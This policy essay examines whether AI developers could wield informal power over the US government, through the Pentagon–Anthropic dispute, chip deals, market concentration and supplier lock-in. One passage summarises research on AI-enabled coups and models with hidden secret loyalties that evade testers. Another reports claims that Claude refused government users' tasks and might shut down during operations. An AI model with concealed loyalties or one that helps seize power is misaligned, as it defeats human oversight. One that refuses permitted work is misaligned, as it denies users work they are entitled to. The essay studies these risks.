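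Federal environmental laws let private groups sue polluters, so enforcement can continue even if an agency ignores pollution by a favoured company. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's behalf three times in a single year. It tried to block this kind of private suit, and it sided with the company against Colorado's AI law and Minnesota's ban on nudification apps.

The administration might have done the same for any developer, because it wants companies to build data centres quickly and dislikes state AI laws in general. The evidence of favouritism would be stronger if the department stayed silent in a similar suit against a company that Trump disliked. A judge also has to agree with the department's argument, and the department's support did not get Minnesota's law suspended.

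### Musk's rise and fall in 2025

Musk, who controls xAI, has come closer to holding power inside the federal government than any other technology executive. He spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024. From January 2025 he directed the Department of Government Efficiency, a team that cut staff and contracts across the government, including at agencies that regulated his companies or bought from them.

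One of these agencies was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had prepared to supervise payment apps while Musk's social network, X, was planning a payment service. In February 2025 the administration told the bureau's staff to stop nearly all their work. This looks bad by the enforcement test, but Republicans had wanted to close the bureau since its creation, so they may not have needed encouragement from Musk.

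Musk left the government at the end of May and attacked the president's tax and spending bill. Trump withdrew his nomination of Jared Isaacman, a SpaceX customer and friend of Musk, to run NASA. On 5 June he wrote that cancelling Musk's government contracts and subsidies would be the easiest way to save money, and Tesla's shares fell by 14% that day. Within about six weeks, Congress had also passed the bill, which ended the tax credit for buyers of electric cars.

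But Trump didn't cancel the contracts. Musk briefly threatened to retire Dragon, the SpaceX capsule that NASA relied on to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and, according to press reports, concluded that the government could not do without most of them. In July the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, the same maximum it offered Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Trump and Musk later made up. Trump nominated Isaacman again in November, and the Senate confirmed him in December.

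Musk's personal influence ended with a quarrel, before any change of administration, but SpaceX kept its position because the government needed its rockets. A company that wants lasting power probably gains more from being hard to replace than from being close to the president.

### Government stakes in chip companies

Trump has also made chip companies pay for his approval. In April 2025 his administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied the president in person, and the administration reversed its decision in July. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales in return for export licences. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, for a 25% share.

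Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, so it is about as close to dominance as any company in the industry. It got a rule changed by persuading President Trump alone, despite objections from members of both parties who feared the chips would help China's military. But Nvidia had to pay for the change, and Trump could raise the price. A company can gain a great deal from access to a powerful president while the president remains in charge.

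Intel was in a weaker position. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in China. Tan visited the White House a few days later, and on 22 August the government agreed to take about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded to Intel, mostly as grants for chip manufacturing. Tan kept his job and Trump began to praise him.

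A government that takes a stake in a company to discipline it can end up protecting it. The government took no seat on Intel's board, but it now makes money when Intel's shares rise. Officials therefore have a reason to favor Intel when they choose between it and a competitor or decide whether to take it to court. A stake in a leading AI developer would create the same problem on a larger scale, because the government would part-own a company whose safety it was supposed to judge.

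### Anthropic's two refusals

The most serious attempt to discipline an AI company began as a contract negotiation. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company had already relaxed its usual terms for the military, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

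In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace these restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company kept them because Dario Amodei, its chief executive, thought that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. He also thought that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people.

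Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). So the two sides mostly disagreed about who should set the limits on military use. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth argued that this was up to elected leaders and their appointees, and that a supplier should not have a veto.

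That is a reasonable principle. If the military depended on one AI company with no substitute, the company's terms of use could become military policy, and voters could not change them. Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. He writes that a company may decline the government's business, but a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain about what their systems will do.

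In early 2026, however, the military had substitutes. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to one of them. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as a necessity.

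Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs." About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Both gave the Pentagon up to six months to switch to other suppliers. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

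The paperwork came later. On 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, wrote a four-page memo saying that Anthropic could disable or alter its models during a military operation. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

### What the courts decided

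Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws, and Congress had assigned cases under one of them to the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the bans and one designation on 26 March, and ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation in April, and upheld it by 2 votes to 1 on 25 September. The table compares the two final rulings, using Lin's order and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

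| Question | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | Section 3252, a law on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What is a supply chain risk? | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
| Can Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not after the Pentagon has installed it | Yes, through the training of each new version |
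| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish the company's public criticism | Because the company refused an essential contract term |
| Did the company get proper notice? | No | The delay did it no lasting harm |
| Result | Designation and wider bans struck down | Designation remains in force |

The difference between the two laws explains part of the disagreement. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion under the narrower definition. But that difference doesn't explain why the judges disagreed about motive, because the First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its opinions under either law.

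Lin relied mainly on what officials wrote and when they wrote it. Anthropic's two restrictions had existed for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top secret clearance and praised its work. Officials identified no supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael's memo then listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Government lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The government's only remaining reason was that it did not trust Anthropic, which Lin attributed to the company's criticism.

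The D.C. Circuit's majority, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, thought the contract term was a sufficient explanation. Amodei had argued for AI regulation for years without losing government business, and Hegseth had explicitly tied his ultimatum to the term. The majority also took the operational danger seriously. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

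The judges also drew different conclusions from the same technical facts. Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude or switch off a model the military has installed, and the Pentagon tests every new version before using it. Lin thought these facts answered the fear of sabotage. The D.C. Circuit replied that the Pentagon will always need new versions, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber."

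The refusal probably did cause the break, since Hegseth had said in advance what would follow. But while a refusal to sell on certain terms is a reason to buy from someone else, it is a poor reason to forbid every military contractor to do any business with the company, and Lin found that no law allowed Hegseth to do that. Even the government's own lawyers retreated from the ban, telling Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley.

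Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought Congress had aimed the 2018 law at secret subversion, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront" limits on the use of its product. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between agreeing to the secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat. Under the majority's definition, a defence secretary could probably designate any developer, because all of them shape their models through training.

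On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

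In March, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) called the designation "a show of force that will not stick" in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*. Their prediction was right about one designation and, so far, wrong about the other.

### How much the punishment hurt

The announcements immediately led more than a hundred corporate customers to contact Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The company estimated that the full set of bans would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone.

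Yet the government still relied on Anthropic. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Journalists soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were using it, and senior White House staff met Amodei to discuss working together. Anthropic's valuation rose during the year, although Lin thought her injunction was part of the reason.

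In June the administration acted against the company again. Its export-control order, which also covered Mythos 5, made the company withdraw Fable 5. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* called the order rushed and legally dubious. But it noted that Anthropic had long asked for a government authority that could block unsafe models, so the order was not simply a defeat for the company's policies.

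These events are strong evidence against informal rule by Anthropic, because a government it had openly opposed took away contracts and access and defeated it in a major court case. They are weaker evidence that a president could control a dominant firm. Hegseth could exclude Anthropic from the Pentagon because he had other suppliers, and officials elsewhere in the government returned to the company when it had a model they badly wanted.

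### How well courts limit a president

Courts can act quickly if a judge suspends a government decision before the case is over. Lin did so 17 days after Anthropic sued. But Slaughter was out of office for nearly all of the fifteen months before the final ruling in her case, because the Supreme Court suspended a lower court's order to reinstate her. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the justices also used emergency orders to let Trump dismiss members of three other agencies long before they decided whether such dismissals were legal. Members of at least eight agencies sued over their removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. For most of them, a final victory would have come too late to help much.

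A company can suffer lasting damage even when it wins quickly in court. Federal agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of Trump's post, nearly a month before Lin stopped them. A smaller company might have lost most of its customers by then.

National security makes judges more cautious. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with military technology during the conflict with Iran, according to the order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block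 US Supply-Risk Label*. Trump appointed both, and Joe Biden appointed Lin (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). But Henderson, who sided with Anthropic in September, is also a Republican appointee.

The same caution could protect a favoured company. The Pentagon cited national security to exclude Anthropic, and the Justice Department cited it to defend xAI against the NAACP. AI companies increasingly work for the military, so the government could cite national security in almost any case about a leading developer, including cases about pollution.

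Court orders also work only if the executive branch obeys them. In Anthropic's case, Lin noted that the government had complied with her first injunction for more than five months and had never asked a higher court for an emergency pause. The government's record elsewhere is worse. In 2025 a federal judge in Washington found probable cause to hold officials in contempt over deportation flights that left despite his order. Officials can also obey an order and still get much of what they want. Lin's ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, so a defence secretary can give every future contract to its competitors as long as he chooses them lawfully.

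Courts limit presidential power least when the government favours a company. Anthropic could go to court because the government had harmed it. To sue in federal court, a person or company must show a specific injury, and a favour to one company usually injures everyone else only slightly. Taxpayers generally cannot sue just because the government has wasted their money. For this reason, the Supreme Court refused in 2006 to let Ohio taxpayers challenge tax breaks for the carmaker DaimlerChrysler. Decisions not to enforce the law are even harder to challenge. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have presumed that they may not review an agency's choice not to act against a company.

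The 15% payment in Nvidia's deal was open to an obvious legal objection, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. But the companies that would pay it preferred selling chips to challenging the payment in court, and nobody else had a clear right to sue.

Congress can partly fill this gap by letting private groups sue to enforce a law, as it has done for pollution. Competitors can also help, because a company that unfairly loses a contract has a specific injury to sue over. In 2014 SpaceX sued the Air Force for awarding a large order of rocket launches to its only established rival without competition, and the Air Force settled by opening more launches to other bidders. If one AI company had no serious competitors, the government could favour it for years without harming anyone who had both the right and the money to sue.

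## Rival firms, and how much the government depends on any one of them

No company dominated advanced AI at the end of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had models that could do most of the same work, and the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's Claude on its classified systems in about seven months. But faster AI research could turn a small lead into a large one, and the government depends on some suppliers that would be harder to replace than a model.

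### Who leads in late 2026

Anthropic has the highest revenue of the companies that mainly sell AI, though its lead is smaller than the reported figures suggest. Its run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, reached about $81 billion at the end of October (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate had stayed at about $50 billion for two months.

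Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. When a cloud provider sells $100 of Anthropic's AI, Anthropic counts the whole $100 as revenue and treats the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales through cloud providers. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's revenue would be about $70 billion a year, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic's run rate also exaggerates the effect of one strong month. Its actual revenue from July to September was equivalent to about $68 billion a year.

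The ranking of the leading AI firms has changed quickly. Anthropic's revenue run rate was only $9 billion at the end of 2025, but it then overtook OpenAI's (You and Bye 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). Anthropic lost ground again in the third quarter, partly because customers disliked some of its models and OpenAI's new one was impressive, according to Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Anthropic's revenue still grew by more than 45% that quarter.

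Tests of model quality do not show a clear winner either. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test of unfamiliar puzzles, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70%. But ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified a perfect score for Astra on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

Other companies are ahead in other ways. OpenAI said in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. Meta can put its AI in front of the more than three billion people who use its apps every day. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which serves SpaceXAI, is the world's largest AI data centre. Amazon's model, Ergo, is well behind the best, passing 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test against 85% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Amazon designs its own AI chips, and Anthropic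 has agreed to use up to five gigawatts of them, about the output of five nuclear reactors.

Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic and rent it computing power, while selling AI of their own. They can profit if Anthropic succeeds, but they could hinder the company if it threatened their other businesses, so a company in this position has to bargain with its competitors before it can dominate them.

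Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit the leading firms' power, because a developer can't cut off a customer that already has a copy. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the most advanced models by about three months on average. They protect the American military less than most buyers, because the strongest ones are Chinese. American ones such as Ergo are cheaper than the leading closed models but less capable.

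### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each firm's percentage share of a market and adds the results. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. A market with a single firm scores 10,000 (100 squared), while one with a hundred equal firms scores 100. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US antitrust agencies classify any market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

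Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that 40% of companies' spending on language models went to Anthropic, 27% to OpenAI, 21% to Google and 12% to smaller developers. The table compares these shares with a hypothetical market in which one firm has 70%.

| Firm | Share in 2025 | Share squared | Invented share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
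| Largest | 40% | 1,600 | 70% | 4,900 |
| Second | 27% | 729 | 15% | 225 |
| Third | 21% | 441 | 10% | 100 |
| All others | 12% | 0 to 144 | 5% | 0 to 25 |
| Index | | 2,770 to 2,914 | | 5,225 to 5,250 |

The last 12% would add 144 points if it all belonged to one firm, and almost nothing if hundreds of firms shared it. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. The 2025 market had the equivalent of about three and a half equal-sized firms, and the invented market has fewer than two.

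By either calculation the market is highly concentrated, but the index does not show whether the leader will keep its position. Menlo estimated that OpenAI had 50% of this spending in 2023, when Anthropic had 12% and Google 7%. Those three shares alone give an index of 2,693, close to the 2025 figure, but OpenAI lost nearly half its share over the next two years. The estimates also leave out consumers, who use ChatGPT heavily.

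A firm with 70% of sales might not be dominant in the sense that matters for informal rule. If its customers could move to a rival within a month and lose little, it could not threaten them with much. But a firm with 30% of sales could be dominant if it had the only model that could defend the country's power grids.

### How one company could pull ahead

The most discussed route to dominance is AI that speeds up AI research. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its closest rival, and both then automate their research so that it runs ten times as fast. The rival is still three months behind, but three months now bring as much progress as two and a half years did before, so a lead that customers barely noticed could become very large.

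The tenfold figure is invented, and several things could shrink the lead. However quickly AI comes up with ideas, researchers need chips to test them. Rivals can hire the leader's staff, copy its published methods and train their own models on its models' answers. They are also trying to automate AI research themselves. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock market filing as making automated AI research the core of its business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. We would expect such a plan and warning from a company in a close race.

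A leading AI firm could protect its advantage by keeping its best model for its own use. Rivals could not learn from the model, and officials would struggle to judge what the firm could do. California's SB 53 helps officials a little by requiring the largest developers to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they find in models they use internally.

Anthropic would also lose sales if it kept a model to itself, which it could hardly afford for long. It has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The total is about eleven times its run-rate revenue. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers have made no matching commitment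 and can leave at any time. Google and Meta, which make large profits from advertising, could keep a model to themselves for much longer.

Control of chips is a third possible route. A company that reserved most of the world's advanced chips could leave its rivals unable to train competitive models, even if they had better ideas. No developer is close to doing this now, because Nvidia sells to nearly everyone and Google and Amazon design alternatives. The government could concentrate chips in one company more easily than any company could by itself, by choosing one developer for a national project and directing chips to it.

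### What a single leading project could do

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. People who try to take over a state have always needed help from soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom refuse. AI systems that could do this work might obey one person. Their developers might also give them secret loyalties that testers would struggle to find.

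On this account, the risk is greatest if automated research puts one project far ahead. A few people there could have sole access to AI that is better than any human team at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. Nobody else would have AI good enough to detect or resist what they were doing. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent groups, including other branches of government, and to let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties.

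Informal rule is less extreme than a coup and would not require an army, but a company's staff can resist either. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a military AI programme, in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. Pressure from OpenAI's employees may have helped persuade Greg Brockman to stop funding Leading the Future. If AI replaced most of a company's staff, far fewer people could put this kind of pressure on its leaders.

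In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give reasons to doubt that power would shift so fast. They expect AI to be transformative and take seriously the idea that it could automate AI research. But they think its effects on society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Much of politics is open-ended, since a company cannot repeat a Senate negotiation a thousand times to find out what works.

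The Pentagon is a good example of these delays. One official told DefenseScoop that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed the systems, which could not run AI agents or give the AI access to an inbox (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A better model would not have solved either problem.

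These delays make it less likely that the government will soon hand its main functions to one company's AI. They do less to limit the gap between companies, because an AI developer can use a new model in its own research without waiting for a procurement office. They could also weaken oversight, since officials limited to slow, restricted tools would find it harder to check a company whose staff use the best ones.

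### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was an unplanned test of how hard it is to change AI suppliers. When the dispute began, Claude was the only leading model on the military's classified networks. The Pentagon used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok only for unclassified work. A defence official admitted that Claude would be difficult to replace quickly because its rivals were "just behind" in specialised government uses (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026)). A day later, Axios quoted a senior official saying it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" (Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026)).

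Users inside the department expected replacing Claude to take up to 18 months, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months*. Signing a new contract was easier than the technical work. Staff had built Claude into other software, so they would have to retrain tools, rebuild the connections between systems and test everything again. Some military users thought Claude was better than the alternatives and put off switching, and others prepared to go back to it once the dispute ended (Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026)).

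The switch took much less than 18 months. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), about a month after Hegseth's six-month deadline.

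Palantir's Maven Smart System had used Claude, but the company's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that replacing it had no operational impact. The replacements were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

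Both men had an interest in saying that things had gone well, because Michael had led the fight with Anthropic and Sankar was describing his own company's product to the public. Later in October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement. Outsiders cannot compare the results because the work is classified. But the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to other models before the appeals court ruled in its favour in late September.

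Anthropic's position as the sole supplier gave it little leverage. Amalgamated Copper got its way in Montana in 1903 because the state had nothing to replace the mines with. In 2026, however, three rivals were close behind Anthropic and willing to accept terms it refused. Anthropic had also offered to help with the transition, whereas a supplier that wanted to use its position would have made leaving slow and expensive.

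Michael called the reliance on one model a mistake in itself, because any developer can fall behind. GenAI.mil, an AI service for more than three million military staff and contractors, began with only Gemini in December 2025 and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. An official said the department wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock" (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). But the department cannot choose freely among all developers. ChatGPT needed months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it even for unclassified work, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Small companies may struggle to pay for such testing, although generals started calling some of them after Anthropic's removal (Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*).

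### Suppliers that are harder to replace

The government can now swap one AI model for another fairly easily, but it would have much more trouble replacing some of the systems around the models.

| Government use | Supplier | How easily could the government switch? |
|---|---|---|
| AI models for classified military work | OpenAI, Google, xAI, open-weight models | It replaced Claude in about seven months |
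| GenAI.mil, for unclassified military work | Google, OpenAI, xAI | Staff can already choose between models |
| Maven Smart System, for intelligence and targeting | Palantir | With difficulty, because Palantir owns it |
| A custom Navy cloud | Microsoft | It would have to rebuild the system |
| Flying astronauts to the space station | SpaceX | It had no ready substitute in 2025 |

Taxpayers paid for developing Maven, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. Maven uses AI models to turn data from sensors, data brokers and the open web into recommendations. Toh and Mullins argue that this is the more important kind of dependence, since the military rents the system that organises its information. They trace this dependence to decades of outsourcing, during which the government lost much of its ability to build and maintain technology itself.

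Officials have sometimes deepened the dependence. In a $244 million memo in August 2026, the Pentagon skipped the usual process for justifying purchases without competition and urged agencies to find ways to work with Palantir (Wakeman 2026, *Palantir's no-bid pipeline just got bigger*). Palantir does not need the best AI model of its own to benefit from this, because it can put whichever model is best into its platform, as it did when Claude left.

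An AI developer could reach the same position by becoming the platform an agency runs on. An AI agent that had handled an agency's email, records and benefit claims for three years would be much harder to replace than a chatbot, particularly if the developer stored the agency's data in a format that only its own products could use. This dependence is more likely to give the developer lasting leverage than having the best model in any particular month.

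Dependence on a firm can start with low prices. In 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, arranged for them to use ChatGPT or Claude for $1 and Gemini for less than 50 cents. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, compares current AI deals with the "free" security upgrades that technology companies gave the government after cyberattacks in the early 2020s, and warns that such offers have a cost later. Dudley also found weaknesses in how the government checks its cloud suppliers. Musk's efficiency team cut the small office that does these checks, and the companies being assessed pay the supposedly independent assessors.

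Agencies can reduce their dependence on a supplier through contracts that let them own and export their data and test a second supplier every year. GSA has proposed a standard clause for AI purchases, but Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to parts of it, including the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The objection about open-source AI is a good one, because open-source models are among the best protections against dependence on one supplier. Toh and Mullins want the government to go further and rebuild its own ability to run the most important data systems, though they accept that this would cost more at first.

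### Could an AI company demand a rescue?

A company can also gain leverage if its failure would hurt the whole economy. The seven largest technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500's value in late 2025, and nearly all of them were investing heavily in AI. Tens of millions of Americans own these shares through their retirement savings.

The companies' finances are also closely connected. Amazon's profits for the second quarter of 2026 included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from its stake in Anthropic. In the third quarter, Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings. Ehsan notes that some of the money the two companies invest in Anthropic returns to them as payments for cloud computing, which makes it hard to tell how much of the demand would exist without the investment. If Anthropic could not pay for the capacity it has promised to buy, its suppliers would lose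 both revenue and the value of their shares.

The government has not usually rescued companies just because their share prices fell. The Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, and the government let hundreds of internet companies fail. It rescued the banks in 2008 because their collapse would have stopped lending and payments. An AI company would have a stronger claim to a rescue if banks and insurers had lent heavily to build its data centres, or if hospitals and the military could not work without its models. Anthropic's planned sale of up to $64 billion in shares to the public would add a political reason to rescue it, since more voters would lose money if the company failed.

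The government can rescue a company without putting it in charge. When it saved the insurer AIG in 2008, it took almost 80% of the shares and replaced the chief executive. When it invested in Intel in 2025, it received about a tenth of the shares. A rescue would be a sign of informal rule if the company's owners kept control and set the conditions themselves. This would be easiest if officials believed that nobody else could run the company's systems, so market dependence is most dangerous when the government also depends on the product.

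### When rivals compete and when they cooperate

Rivals restrain each other best when one can gain at another's expense. OpenAI took over Pentagon work within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and opposing groups of AI donors partly cancelled out each other's spending in the 2026 elections. A company that asked the government for a special favour would probably face complaints from several competitors with their own lobbyists.

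Competition can also weaken limits that the public might want. During the dispute over Claude, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that three other developers were separately negotiating their own terms with the military. If all four had insisted on the same two restrictions, the Pentagon would have found it much harder to refuse. But four private companies would then have been jointly setting military policy, and Hegseth had already objected to one company doing so. Competition protects the government's authority over its suppliers, whether or not the government uses that authority well.

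Companies have much less reason to oppose each other on rules that would cost all of them money, such as strict liability for harm or higher taxes on data centres. They may lobby together against such rules, which American antitrust law generally allows. The number of rivals is therefore a poor guide to how much resistance there will be, because five companies that want the same law may have more influence than one.

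The companies came unusually close to acting together in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI developers to slow the technology's progress together so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

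The public statements do not prove the allegation. Under a 2007 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs in a case like this must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and competitors do not break the law merely by behaving alike. Executives can praise the same essay without promising one another anything. But one of Altman's remarks may help the plaintiffs. After Amodei suggested that the government issue a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions, Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one before starting work.

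The dispute shows why antitrust law fits AI safety badly. An agreement to delay a dangerous model could protect everyone, including subscribers. It could also let the four leading companies keep their positions and save money on research, and outsiders might not be able to tell which was happening. The plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. That distinction seems right, because a public authority can set conditions and check whether the companies meet them.

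Donald Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law. If four of the leading AI developers together could not quickly get a narrow antitrust exemption, none of them was close to writing the rules alone.

### Can antitrust law stop a dominant firm?

American law allows a company to have a monopoly, but not to gain or keep one by shutting out competitors, for example through exclusive contracts. A developer that reached 70% of the market because its AI improved itself faster than anyone else's would probably not have broken antitrust law.

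The law is stricter about mergers. When two firms merge, the concentration index rises by twice the product of their shares. If Google bought the rest of Anthropic, the index would rise by 1,680 (2 × 40 × 21), based on Menlo's figures. Under the 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 in a highly concentrated market. Regulators have been more lenient about partial stakes. The Justice Department at first wanted to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic in the search case, but dropped the demand in March 2025.

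The Google search case is the best evidence that the government can still take on a very powerful technology company. Trump's first administration sued Google in 2020 over its dominance of internet search, and Biden's took the case to trial. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others billions of dollars to make it the default search engine. Another federal judge ruled against Google's advertising technology business in April 2025. Google has spent heavily on lobbying for many years, but it could not get either party to drop the search case.

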